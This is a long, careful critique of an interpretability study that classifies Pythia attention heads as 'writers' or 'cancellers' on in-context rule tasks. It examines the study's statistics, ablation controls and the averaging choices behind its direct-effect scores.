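Twenty permutations are few for such strict limits. If we counted how many permuted scores were as extreme as the true one, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/21, or about 0.048, and at least 183 of the 384 heads would have to reach it before any passed. To get smaller p-values, we have to assume a distribution for the permuted scores, such as a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the 20 scores. But a spread estimated from 20 values is typically wrong by about 16%, which can turn a p-value of 0.0005 into one of 0.003, so heads near the limit could easily pass with some seeds and fail with others.

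Han-yu Wang then added the heads with the largest absolute scores, whether or not they had passed the test. The number of top-scoring heads was twice the number that had passed, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 50. This ensures that path patching has some candidates even where few heads pass, but it also means that the 10% limit doesn't apply to the shortlist as a whole, since heads that failed the test can make up half of it or more. A false positive does little harm because path patching can still reject it, but no later step can recover a missed head. For example, a head that supports the correct label mostly through a later MLP might have a small attribution score but a clear direct effect in path patching.

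### Stage two: the direct effect as a share of the swing

For path patching, Han-yu Wang used pairs of prompts with the same final digits but different hidden rules. The readout is the log-probability of the label that is correct under the clean prompt's rule, minus that of the other label. The swing is the difference between the clean and corrupted readouts, and measures how much changing the rule moved the model's answer.

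Suppose the readout is +1.2 on the clean prompt and −0.8 on the corrupted one, so the swing is 2.0 nats. We then take a head's output from the clean run and let it act on the corrupted run through the head's direct path only. The head's score is the resulting change divided by the swing:

score = (patched readout − corrupted readout) / (clean readout − corrupted readout)

| Run | Readout | Change from corrupted | Share of the swing |
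|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with head C's clean output | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.20 |
| Corrupted, with head D's clean output | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| Clean | +1.2 | +2.0 | +1.00 |

Head C moves the readout a fifth of the way towards its clean value, and head D moves it away by a tenth of the swing. Han-yu Wang calls a head a writer if its average score is at least +0.05 and a canceller if it is at most −0.05, so C is a writer and D a canceller. The sign always comes from path patching, so a head shortlisted with a negative attribution score can still be a writer if its direct effect is positive.

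Dividing by the swing makes it easier to compare models and tasks. An effect of 0.1 nats is a fortieth of a 4-nat swing but a fifth of a 0.5-nat swing. But the same cut-off then corresponds to effects of different sizes in different prompts. When the swing is 2 nats, a score of 0.05 is an effect of 0.1 nats, which changes the ratio of the two labels' probabilities by about 10%. When the swing is just over 0.5 nats, the same score changes the ratio by only about 2.5%.

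Wang also computed a confidence interval for each head by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample from the available pairs, allowing repeats, and recalculating the head's average score. Wang repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Wang then applied the same 10% correction as in stage one to the p-values for the direct effects.

With enough pairs, a head could pass the significance test with a score of only 0.01, which is too small to be of interest. The cut-off removes such heads. It applies to the estimated score rather than the whole interval, so a head with a score of 0.06 and an interval from 0.01 to 0.11 would count as a writer, although its true effect might well be below 0.05.

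The attribution shortlist had 12 to 23 heads in each setting, and 11 to 15 of them met the cut-offs in path patching. Across the six settings, Han-yu Wang classified heads as writers 54 times and as cancellers 27 times. Some heads are counted twice in these totals because the same head can appear in both tasks for one model. Head 11.4 in Pythia-410M, for instance, is the strongest canceller on both tasks.

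The 0.05 cut-off is a convention. Wang found that raising or lowering it by half didn't change how many of the main group-level ablation tests succeeded. That supports the overall pattern, but the classification of a head near the cut-off can still depend on its exact value.

### Two ways to average

A head's effect differs from pair to pair, so its score has to be an average, and there are two ways to calculate it. An earlier version of Wang's paper describes a ratio of means, while the latest version describes a mean of ratios:

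ratio of means = (average change from patching) / (average size of the swing)

mean of ratios = average of (change from patching / swing)

In the first, pairs with large swings count for more, since they contribute more to the denominator and usually also to the numerator. In the second, every pair counts equally. The two can even disagree about a head's sign:

| | Swing | Change from patching | Ratio |
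|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 4.0 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Pair 2 | 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Average | 2.3 | +0.125 | −0.075 |

The head is a writer by the ratio of means, which is 0.125 / 2.3, or about +0.054, but a canceller by the mean of ratios, which is −0.075.

Both averages are valid, but they measure different things. The ratio of means estimates the head's share of the total change in the readout, while the mean of ratios estimates its share in a typical pair. The mean of ratios is much more sensitive to pairs with small swings. If a head changes the readout by 0.1 nats and the swing is 0.02, the ratio is 5, which is enough to outweigh dozens of ordinary pairs in the mean of ratios but would hardly affect the ratio of means.

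A swing is negative when the model prefers the correct label less on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. This reverses the sign of a head's ratio. For example, if the swing is −1.0 and a head's clean output raises the readout by 0.2, the head has supported the correct label, but its ratio is −0.2. The ratio of means avoids this by using the swing's absolute value.

In the latest version, Han-yu Wang keeps only pairs with a swing above +0.5 nats. The earlier version describes a filter that also keeps pairs with swings below −0.5. Both versions report 54 writers and 27 cancellers. If the calculation had changed, we would expect at least a few heads near the cut-offs to change groups, so the revision probably corrected only the description.

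### What the filter leaves out

The filter keeps 96 to 121 of the 200 pairs, depending on the setting. It removes the rest because changing the rule either hardly affected the model's answer or moved it the wrong way. The share removed is large, but this is not surprising given that the models choose the correct label only 55% to 61% of the time.

Leaving these pairs out is reasonable because, if the model's answer doesn't respond to the rule, it makes little sense to ask what share of the response a head supplied. But the scores then describe only prompts on which the model responded in the right direction, and they can't show why it didn't on the others. Halving the number of pairs also makes a head's average score about 1.4 times as uncertain.

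A less obvious problem is that the heads being scored help determine which pairs pass the filter. A canceller makes the swing smaller, so the pairs on which it is strongest are more likely to drop out. Suppose the rest of the model produces a swing of 0.6 nats on every pair, and a canceller subtracts 0.3 on half of them, leaving swings of 0.3 and 0.6. The filter keeps only the pairs with a swing of 0.6, where the head does nothing, so its score is zero even though its average effect over all the pairs is −0.15 nats, a third of the average swing.

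The filter has the opposite effect on writers. If the rest of the model produces a swing of 0.4 on every pair and a writer adds 0.3 on half of them, only that half passes the filter. The writer's score is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, even though it contributes only about 27% of the average swing over all pairs.

These examples are extreme, and the bias would be small for heads whose effects vary little between pairs. But it could still explain some of the two-to-one ratio of writers to cancellers. The ratio of means over all 200 pairs doesn't need a filter, so reporting it as well would show how much the filter matters.

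### Comparison with ranking by size

Han-yu Wang compared the signed lists with a simpler method that ignores direction. It replaces the output of one head at a time with that head's average for the task, records the absolute change in the readout, and keeps the 20 heads with the largest changes. The table gives the number of writers and cancellers among those 20.

| Task and model | Writers in the top 20 | Cancellers in the top 20 |
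|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 0 of 8 | 2 of 6 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 1 of 9 | 4 of 4 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 0 of 10 | 3 of 4 |
| **Hierarchical, total** | **1 of 27** | **9 of 14** |
| Modular, 410M | 5 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Modular, 1B | 5 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| Modular, 1.4B | 6 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| **Modular, total** | **16 of 27** | **1 of 13** |

On the hierarchical task, the ranking found most of the cancellers but almost none of the writers, and on the modular task it did the reverse. It did no better than chance at finding the group it missed on each task, since 20 heads chosen at random for each would include about two of the 27 writers on the hierarchical task and about one of the 13 cancellers on the modular task.

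Among the top 20 heads on the hierarchical task, nearly all those with a known direct effect on the correct answer make it less likely, so it would be badly wrong to assume that the top 20 produce that answer. The ranking doesn't show whether a head raises or lowers the answer, because a head that adds 0.3 nats and one that subtracts 0.3 have the same rank.

Wang concludes that ranking by magnitude selects whichever role dominates the task. But the loss of direction can't fully explain this. If we ranked the shortlisted heads by the absolute size of their direct effects, every writer and canceller would rank above every head below the cut-off. We couldn't tell writers from cancellers, but both groups would be included.

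The ranking also uses total effects, while path patching uses direct ones. A writer can drop out of the top 20 if a later head counteracts most of what it writes, and a head that acts mainly through later components can take its place. This seems to happen often, since 50 of the 60 places on the hierarchical task and 43 of the 60 on the modular task went to heads that are neither writers nor cancellers. To find out how much the missing sign alone matters, one would have to compare signed and unsigned rankings of the same kind of effect.

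### Are these function-vector heads?

Han-yu Wang describes writers and cancellers as two populations of function-vector heads, and treats ranking by absolute ablation effect as a substitute for the usual method of finding such heads. But the usual method, described in the first section, ranks heads by how much their average outputs raise the correct answer's probability in prompts with shuffled example answers. It keeps the sign of each head's effect, so a head that lowers this probability ranks at the bottom.

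A canceller could still be selected this way. The inserted output also affects later components, so a head that directly opposes the correct answer may raise its probability overall if it gives later heads information about the task. We don't know whether any of the 27 cancellers does this, because Wang didn't run the standard selection on the same models and tasks, a limitation Wang acknowledges. Until someone does, it is safer to call the writers and cancellers candidate function-vector heads.

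Running the standard method on these tasks would also require deciding which prompts to average over. In a task such as giving the opposite of a word, every prompt demonstrates the same function. But each of Wang's two families contains four rules, so an average over a whole family would mix them and might represent the prompt format better than it represents any one rule. A separate average for each rule would be closer to the original method.

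The method used to select heads can affect how well the resulting function vector works. *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (Pham, Segeler and colleagues, 2026) studied vectors that represent instructions. It selected heads with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output score backwards through the layers and divides it among the components. This substantially improved accuracy and took less computation. Two selection methods may therefore find different heads, even when both aim to find those that represent the task.

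If cancellers belong to the function vector, leaving them out might make it more effective. Han-yu Wang tested this by comparing a vector made from writers alone with one made from the full set of heads, adding each to the stream just before the final normalisation. The writers' vector moved the readout further towards the correct label in all six settings. This is roughly what we would expect, because writers were chosen for their positive direct effects, and a vector added at that point has no later layers to act through.

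In a second test, Wang replaced heads' outputs with their task averages instead of adding a vector. Replacing only the writers' outputs gave accuracy no better than replacing all the heads' outputs, and in some settings worse. Wang attributes this to the cancellers' opposition on the individual prompt, which remains when only the writers' outputs are replaced but is removed when the cancellers' outputs are replaced too.

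## Is the division more than a result of sorting heads by sign?

Han-yu Wang used path patching to measure the direct effect of one head at a time. To test whether the labels also predict the effect of a whole group, Wang set each group's outputs to zero and measured the readout on 500 new pairs of prompts. This time the other heads' outputs could change in response, so the result is the group's total effect. The table shows how far the readout moved, in nats, for each group.

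| Task and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

Removing the cancellers raised the readout by 0.13 to 0.29 nats in all six settings, and removing the writers lowered it by 0.25 to 0.99. A rise of 0.29 nats multiplies the odds of the correct label by about 1.3, while a fall of 0.99 divides them by about 2.7.

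In Pythia-410M on the hierarchical rules, the two effects were nearly equal in size, and removing both groups left the readout unchanged. A researcher who removed all 14 heads together might conclude that none of them mattered.

### Why sorted groups tend to pass

An obvious objection to this test is that the way the heads were sorted makes the result unsurprising. Wang put the heads that support the correct label in one group and the heads that oppose it in another, then found that removing the supporters hurts and removing the opponents helps.

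Suppose the effects of a hundred heads follow a single bell curve centred on zero, and the heads on either side of zero differ in no other way. If we put every head with an effect above +0.05 in one group and every head with an effect below −0.05 in another, the two groups will have opposite effects on new prompts, as long as each head's effect is roughly repeatable. There will also be a clear gap between the groups, but only because we left out the heads in the middle. The model would still contain only one kind of head, with effects that vary in size and sign.

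In an earlier version of the paper, Wang accepts part of this objection, noting that the definition of the roles determines which way each group should move the readout. The size of the effects and how well they separate on new prompts remain to be tested.

Wang also required the effect of removing both groups to be smaller than the sizes of the two separate effects added together. This sounds like a test of whether the groups counteract each other, but it follows almost automatically from the opposite signs. The calculation here is ours, not Wang's. Let removing the writers change the readout by −w and removing the cancellers change it by +c. If the effects simply add, removing both changes the readout by c − w, and the size of that change is

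|c − w| = w + c − 2 × (the smaller of w and c)

This is always less than w + c. On the modular rules in Pythia-1B, for example, w is 0.99 and c is 0.21. Simple addition gives a joint effect of −0.78, which is what Wang measured. Its size is 35% below w + c, which is 1.20. The condition would fail only if the groups interacted so strongly that the joint effect differed from the simple sum by at least twice the smaller effect. In the table, this difference is at most 0.09 nats.

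Pooling the six settings, Wang reports that the joint effects are 55% smaller than the sum of the sizes of the separate effects. If the effects in the table had added exactly, the reduction would have been about 52%. Nearly all of the reduction therefore comes from adding effects with opposite signs.

The near-perfect addition also suggests that the cancellers, taken as a group, have most of their effect whether or not the writers are present. In the first section's model, head B opposes the answer only because it reads what head A wrote. Removing A lowers the readout by 0.5 and removing B raises it by 1.5, which would add up to +1.0, but removing both lowers it by 0.5. If Wang's cancellers worked like B, the joint effects would fall below the sums by about as much as the cancellers' own effect. The largest shortfall in the table is 0.04 nats, in a setting where the cancellers' effect is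 0.29. The name "canceller" therefore describes the arithmetic at the readout better than it describes any reaction to the writers.

### What the new prompts could have shown

The group effects were likely but not certain to have opposite signs. A head's direct effect can be positive while its total effect is negative, if later heads respond strongly enough. Zero ablation also removes the head's whole output, whereas path patching only replaced it with the output from another prompt. If chance had produced most of the direct effects on the first 200 pairs, the group effects would have shrunk towards zero on the new pairs.

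At the level of groups, later layers didn't reverse the effects, and selection by luck can't explain them. Wang also reassigned the roles using five random halves of the discovery prompts and tested them on the other halves, and the division held each time in every setting. An individual head could still behave differently, since one head whose total effect goes the wrong way need not change the sign of its group's effect.

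### Shuffling the labels

In the earlier version, Wang keeps the same heads but randomly reassigns the labels "writer" and "canceller" 10,000 times. For each shuffle, Wang subtracts the cancellers' effect from the writers' effect. If the real labels carry no information about the new prompts, the real difference should be typical of the shuffled differences.

| Task and model | Contrast, real labels (nats) | p-value |
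|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.435 | 0.0024 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.607 | 0.0047 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.275 | 0.0035 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.361 | 0.0116 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.683 | 0.0010 |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.223 | 0.1040 |

The real labels did better than chance in five settings out of six. The exception was Pythia-1.4B on the modular rules, where about one shuffle in ten gave a contrast at least as large. (These contrasts are all smaller than the ones we get by subtracting the columns of the first table, so the shuffle test must use a different ablation or a different calculation.)

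This is a fair test of whether the labels predict anything, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the bell-curve example would pass it too. For example, six heads might have repeatable effects of +0.10, +0.08, +0.06, −0.06, −0.08 and −0.10 nats. Sorting them by sign gives two groups with totals of +0.24 and −0.24. Of the 20 ways to divide six heads into two labelled groups of three, only this division and its mirror image produce a contrast that large. With a dozen or more heads, sorting by a repeatable number will nearly always beat shuffling. The test can rule out noise as the source of the signs, but the objection applies even if the signs are real.

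### Comparison with other heads

Another control in the earlier version replaces the heads instead of the labels. For each setting, Wang made ten random draws of heads from outside the validated set, matching the validated heads' ranks by attribution score as closely as possible. For this comparison, Wang divided both the drawn heads and the validated heads by the sign from attribution rather than path patching.

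| Average size of effect (nats) | Validated heads | Matched random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Removing heads with positive scores | 0.143 | 0.036 |
| Removing heads with negative scores | 0.200 | 0.027 |

Summed over the two rows, the validated heads have about five times the effect of the random ones, so sorting just any heads by sign would not produce effects this large. But the random heads are not closely matched to the validated ones. The shortlist already contained the heads with the largest attribution scores, so the replacements had to come from further down the ranking or from heads that had failed in path patching. We would expect both kinds to have smaller effects. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the selected heads matter more than others, but it doesn't show that they form two populations.

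The same control also confirms that the joint condition is weak. Wang tested a slightly stricter form, which requires a reduction of more than 0.005 nats, and found that it held in 46 of the 60 random draws (77%). The other draws probably failed because such small effects don't reliably keep their signs, and when both groups move the readout the same way, neither offsets the other. Wang concludes that the reduction is only descriptive, which seems right.

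The latest version of the paper omits the tests with shuffled labels and random heads, but it reports the ablations more fully, with confidence intervals for zero and mean ablation. It therefore gives less evidence against the objection, although the omitted tests could not have settled the question.

### Differences that the sorting doesn't produce

A better reply would be to show that writers and cancellers differ in some way that was not used to sort them. Wang measured where the heads attend from the last position, averaged over 32 prompts. Writers put 34% to 52% of their attention on the labels of the examples, depending on the setting, and cancellers put 9 to 17 percentage points less there. Cancellers put more on the punctuation and spaces between the examples, at 15% to 29% compared with 4% to 17% for writers. Both differences were in the same direction in all six settings.

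Sorting heads by sign does not force this result. As the first section explained, a head's attention is separate from the sign of its output, and cancellers that read exactly what the writers read would have passed the ablation test just as well.

The six settings use three models, and the same head can be a canceller on both tasks, so they aren't six independent confirmations. The two groups also sit at different depths. In the 24-layer models, cancellers are mostly in early and middle layers and none appear after layer 19, while the last writers are in layers 21 to 23. If earlier heads attend more to punctuation in general, part of the difference would come from depth rather than role. Comparing each canceller with heads in the same layer that have almost no direct effect would separate the two explanations.

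If cancellers attend more to punctuation, they might also be attention sinks, heads that concentrate their attention on uninformative tokens and whose effect depends little on those tokens' content. Wang tested this by dividing each canceller's attribution score among its source positions. For 20 of the 27 cancellers, most of the opposition came from the content of the examples. For the other seven, it came mainly from the punctuation or the first token. Wang then took the strongest canceller in each setting, kept its attention weights fixed, and shuffled the value vectors among the positions. This removed 52% to 83% of its negative score, so the effect of these heads depends on the content of the tokens they attend to. Wang didn't run the shuffling test on the weaker cancellers, so it provides less evidence about them.

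The directions the heads write in look like further evidence. Wang compared 87 pairs of a writer and a canceller with pairs of other heads from the same layers. In 52 of the 87 pairs, the two directions were more opposed than in 95% of the comparison pairs. Chance would produce about four such pairs. The average cosine was −0.13, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means perpendicular.

This measurement depends partly on the sorting. A head counts as a writer if its output points along the answer direction and as a canceller if its output points against it. Suppose a writer's output has a cosine of +0.35 with the answer direction and a canceller's has −0.35. If the rest of the two vectors is unrelated, the cosine between them will be 0.35 × −0.35, or about −0.12. The sorting alone would therefore produce a mild average opposition. To avoid this, one would have to remove the answer direction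 from both vectors and check whether what remains is still opposed.

The attention results are therefore the best reason to think that the division reflects more than the sign. They show that the groups differ on average, but not whether individual heads fall into two clusters or form a continuum. Answering that would require also examining the heads between −0.05 and +0.05, which the procedure discards.

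### Zero or the average?

When Wang repeated the test with mean ablation, removing writers still lowered the readout and removing cancellers still raised it in all six settings. But on the modular rules in Pythia-1.4B, the cancellers' effect fell from +0.13 to +0.09 nats, below the minimum of 0.10 that Wang had set in advance. On the hierarchical rules in Pythia-410M, removing both groups lowered the readout by 0.17 nats, whereas it had made no difference in the original test.

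Unlike zero ablation, mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output. This part can matter indirectly, through later layers and the normalisation scale, even though a constant push towards "A" cancels out of the average readout over a balanced set of prompts.

So the exact balance between writers and cancellers in that one setting depends on the choice of replacement and isn't a fixed property of the model. It still illustrates how two groups of heads can mask each other's effects. The signs of the heads' effects are much more robust to the choice of replacement than their sizes are.

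### Does the model answer better without its cancellers?

If cancellers make the correct label less likely, removing them should help the model choose it. Wang found that zero-ablating the cancellers raised accuracy in every setting, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Accuracy before ablation ranged from 55% to 61%.

The evidence for any single setting is weak. In the earlier version, the 95% confidence interval excludes zero only for Pythia-410M on the hierarchical rules. With 500 prompts and an accuracy near 58%, the difference between two separate samples has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is larger than most of the reported gains.

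A paired analysis could be more precise, because the model answers the same prompts before and after the ablation. Suppose removing the cancellers corrects 40 answers and spoils 20, for a gain of 4 points. The margin of error is then about 3 points, so the interval excludes zero. If the removal corrects 85 and spoils 65, the gain is still 4 points, but the margin is nearly 5, so the interval includes zero. Reporting how many answers changed in each direction would therefore be more useful than reporting the two accuracies.

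All six gains are positive, which is also some evidence that the division is more than a result of sorting. If the gains were independent and each equally likely to be positive or negative, all six would be positive about 1.6% of the time. But the settings share models, prompt formats and some of the cancellers, so the true odds of a coincidence are higher.

A harder question is what the model should be compared with. Wang describes the two labels as balanced, in which case a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. But Wang also describes drawing the digits and the rule uniformly at random, and without further selection this makes one label more common. Two random digits from 0 to 7 are equal only an eighth of the time, and their sum is divisible by 7 in only 10 of 64 cases. Averaging over the four rules in each family, we get:

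| Task | Share of pairs that satisfy the rule | Accuracy of always giving the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 39% | 61% |
| Modular | 29% | 71% |

If the test prompts had these proportions, a constant answer would do at least as well as every model. But the proportions may differ. For example, choosing only pairs of prompts whose two rules give different labels would restore the balance. The score of a constant answer on the 500 test prompts would settle this, but Wang doesn't report it.

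The baseline matters because accuracy can change when a model stops favouring one label. Suppose a model favours "A" by 1 nat on every prompt, and the examples add 0.3 nats for the correct label. The model will always answer "A" and score 50% on balanced prompts. If one head causes this bias, zero-ablating it raises accuracy to 100%, even though the head's effect didn't depend on which label was correct and the average readout stays at 0.3. Removing the cancellers does raise the average readout, so they can't all be heads of this kind, but some of the gain in accuracy might still come from removing a bias.

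Mean ablation is a useful check because it leaves a constant lean in place. Wang's mean-ablation results are puzzling for a simple account of the two groups. When Wang replaced the outputs of writers and cancellers with their averages at the same time, accuracy rose in all six settings. In Pythia-410M on the hierarchical rules, it rose even though the average readout fell by 0.17 nats.

These two results are compatible because accuracy depends only on whether each prompt's readout is above zero. Three prompts with readouts of +3.0, −0.1 and −0.2 average +0.9, with one correct answer. If an ablation changes the readouts to +1.5, +0.2 and +0.1, the average drops to +0.6 but all three answers are correct. A model that is right only 55% to 61% of the time probably has many readouts close to zero, where small changes decide whether the answer is correct. Heads whose outputs vary for reasons unrelated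 to the rule would add noise to those readouts, whichever group the heads belong to.

Removing cancellers is therefore not the only intervention that can raise accuracy. Wang calls it the intervention that the division most directly motivates, but removing the writers along with the cancellers can also improve the model's answers. The rise in the readout is much better evidence for the canceller label than the rise in accuracy is.

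### Other models

Wang ran a lighter version of the procedure in nine further settings: Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on both tasks, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 medium on the modular task only. This version used mean ablation only, with 200 test prompts, or 150 for the largest Pythia and Qwen models.

The signs were as expected in all nine additional settings, as they were in the original six. Twelve of the fifteen settings met all of Wang's conditions under mean ablation. Besides Pythia-1.4B on the modular rules, the exceptions were Pythia-6.9B on the modular rules, where removing the cancellers raised the readout by only 0.05 nats, and Pythia-12B on the hierarchical rules, where removing the writers lowered it by 0.10 nats. The confidence intervals for these two changes include zero.

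These results make it unlikely that opposing heads occur only in small Pythia models. They do little to show whether the heads form two populations, because Wang sorted the heads by sign in each model before removing them. Wang didn't test Llama models or any model trained to follow instructions.

### What a head ablation needs

Even a well-designed comparison is invalid if the code removes the wrong part of the model. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports an audit of existing code for GPT-2 small that was meant to zero one head but instead zeroed a slice of the attention layer's final output.

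The slice looks right because of how the layer stores its results. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, and each produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768, in which numbers 1 to 64 belong to one head, and multiplies the list by the output matrix. The result is another list of 768, but every number in it is a mixture of all 12 heads.

Zeroing a head's output before the output matrix is different from zeroing part of the layer's output after it. Suppose a layer has two heads that produce one number each, a = 2 and b = 3, and the output matrix maps them to (a + b, a − b), which is (5, −1). Setting a to zero before the matrix gives (3, −3), which is what the layer would write without the first head. Setting the first number to zero after the matrix gives (0, −1), which doesn't correspond to removing either head.

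Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. Each prompt has four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should continue with the fourth. The effects of the 144 heads under the wrong method had a correlation of 0.057 with those under the correct one, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. The wrong method does change the model's predictions, so its output would not have alerted a researcher to the error. Huang's code therefore tests whether the ablation zeroes exactly one head's numbers before the output matrix. Wang defines a head's output at this same point.

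The measure also has to be able to show a head's effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right and none of the comparison addition problems. Accuracy couldn't fall any further on the addition problems, and on the copying prompts a head could lower the model's confidence considerably without changing the answer. The log-probability of the correct answer showed changes in both cases, so Huang used it to choose and test the heads.

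Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and measured them on another 100, so that chance effects in the first set would not inflate the result. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. For comparison, 1,000 random sets of five heads averaged 0.029 nats, and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads averaged 0.051. No random set had as large an average effect as the chosen five. The layer-matched sets matter because four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where removing almost any head might disturb every later layer.

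Huang could use so many sets because each one only averages effects already measured for single heads. Wang made far fewer random draws, ten per setting, but removed the heads together, so those results include any interaction between them. Wang matched the draws by attribution rank, not by layer, so the results don't show whether other heads at the cancellers' depth would have similar effects.

A comparison with random heads can change the conclusion. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that removing function-vector heads from Pythia-6.9B clearly lowered accuracy on prompts with a few examples, while removing induction heads lowered it hardly more than removing random heads did. Without this comparison, the drop in accuracy from removing induction heads would have looked like evidence that the task depends on them.

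Finally, a head may matter for a task only because it matters for every task. Huang's five heads affected copying 0.139 nats more than addition, but a comparison with random sets of heads gave a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. The heads passed the same test in DistilGPT2. Huang therefore claims that the heads have a real effect on copying in GPT-2 small, but not that the effect is specific to copying. Huang adds that all of these results come from zero ablation and were not checked with mean ablation.

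Wang's corresponding check compares each canceller's effect on the rule task with its effect on random tokens. In the earlier version, 19 of the 27 cancellers had at least five times as much effect on the rule task, including all eight in Pythia-1.4B but only five of the nine in Pythia-410M. This ratio can become very large when the effect on random tokens is close to zero, and it reached 151 for one head. The check is also easy to pass because random tokens contain no labels, examples or pattern to follow. A head that responds to any list of labelled examples would pass, whatever the rule behind the labels.

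## Does a head keep its role when the task changes?

A head that opposes the right answer in one list of examples might support it in another, depending on what the head reads and what it then writes. Han-yu Wang sorted the positions in each prompt into five kinds and measured how much writers and cancellers attend to each kind when the model predicts the label. The table gives the averages for the hierarchical rules in Pythia-410M. The last two columns use invented values to show how a canceller's attention becomes a score.

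| Position | Writers' attention | Cancellers' attention | Projected value (invented) | Contribution to a canceller's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 35% | 34% | 0 | 0 |
| Commas and spaces | 4% | 15% | −0.1 | −0.015 |
| Digits in the examples | 14% | 11% | −0.2 | −0.022 |
| Labels in the examples | 46% | 33% | −0.5 | −0.165 |
| Final pair of digits | 2% | 7% | −0.1 | −0.007 |

Cancellers attend less to the example labels than writers do and more to the commas and spaces, which Wang calls the format prefix. Yet 20 of the 27 canceller assignments get their negative scores mainly from the digits and labels. This is possible because a position's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its projected value. In the table, the labels get a third of the canceller's attention but supply about four-fifths of its score, while the first token gets slightly more attention than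 the labels and contributes nothing to the score.

The group averages also include the other seven assignments, whose scores come mainly from the first token and the format prefix. These involve only four heads, three of which are cancellers on both tasks. Their contribution is small, totaling −0.24 nats over the six settings in the earlier version of the paper, compared with −1.41 for the other 20. The exception is Pythia-1B on the hierarchical rules, where two of the four cancellers are among these seven and account for nearly half of the total. This is also the setting where cancellers attend least to labels (18%) and most to the format prefix (29%).

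Wang interprets the seven heads as responding to the format rather than the rule. But by the middle layers, the residual stream at a comma may contain information about the preceding example, so a head that attends to commas could still respond to the examples.

### Shuffling what head 11.4 reads

Head 11.4 in Pythia-410M is the strongest canceller on both rule families, and most of its negative score comes from the example labels. When Wang shuffled the head's value vectors but kept its attention weights, the negative score shrank by 82% on the hierarchical rules, from −0.216 to −0.040 nats, and by 52% on the modular rules, from −0.215 to −0.103 nats.

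The test rules out a head that writes the same vector wherever it attends, since shuffling identical vectors would change nothing. It doesn't show that a head's opposition comes from the labels. If it all came from an unusual vector at the first token, shuffling would move that vector to positions with less attention and also remove most of the score. The evidence for the labels comes from splitting the score by source.

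Over many shuffles, every value vector gets the same average weight, so the head's average score is what it would be if the head attended equally to all positions. On the modular rules, about half of head 11.4's opposition would remain, so its opposition doesn't depend entirely on where it attends.

The percentages are imprecise. Wang used 200 prompts and three shuffles for this head, and the 95% confidence intervals for the change correspond to reductions of roughly 37% to 129% on the hierarchical rules and 7% to 96% on the modular ones. A reduction above 100% means that the score became positive. For the strongest cancellers in the six settings, the latest version of the paper reports reductions of 52% to 83%, while the earlier version reports 86% to 113%. The earlier version also gives two figures for head 11.4 on the modular rules, about 53% in one place and 113% in another. Both versions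 still support the claim that shuffling removes at least half of the score.

### Is it copy suppression?

Head 11.4 reads labels and lowers the correct one, which resembles the copy suppression of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. In the earlier version, Wang used the head's weights to argue against this explanation. The OV matrix, which determines what a head writes for each vector it reads, breaks down into pairs of directions. For each pair, the head writes along one direction in proportion to the input's component along the other. If one pair dominated, the head would write along nearly the same line whatever it read.

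No pair dominates in head 11.4. The strongest accounts for 2.8% of the matrix's total squared strength, and the ten strongest together account for 25%. A head in this model has at most 64 such pairs, so equally strong pairs would account for 1.6% each. Across all 27 canceller assignments, the largest share was 7.5%, far below the 50% that Wang required for "rank-1 copy-suppression".

This rules out a head that can write in only one direction, but copy suppression doesn't require one. A head that lowers "love" after reading "love" and "prison" after reading "prison" has to write a different vector for each word. If it suppresses thousands of words, it should have many directions of similar strength, much like head 11.4. McDougall and colleagues therefore tested head 10.7 one token at a time.

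The spectrum also describes everything the head could write, not what it writes on these prompts. One could test for copy suppression here by passing the vectors for "A" and "B" through the OV matrix and checking whether each label lowers its own logit more than the other's. Wang left a full comparison with head 10.7 to future work. However, removing the strongest earlier writer hardly changed head 11.4's score, which counts against a close match because head 10.7 depends on what earlier heads predict.

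### From one rule family to the other

Wang next removed the writers and cancellers found on one rule family and tested the model on 500 prompts from the other. The table shows the change in the readout, in nats.

| Heads found on | Tested on | Model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Modular | 410M | −0.26 | +0.33 |
| Hierarchical | Modular | 1B | −0.79 | +0.10 |
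| Hierarchical | Modular | 1.4B | −0.37 | +0.17 |
| Modular | Hierarchical | 410M | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Modular | Hierarchical | 1B | −0.57 | +0.23 |
| Modular | Hierarchical | 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.11 |

Every group kept its sign, and no confidence interval includes zero. Many heads were selected independently on both families. In the earlier version, the overlap in each model was three cancellers and between five and eight writers. No head was a writer on one family and a canceller on the other.

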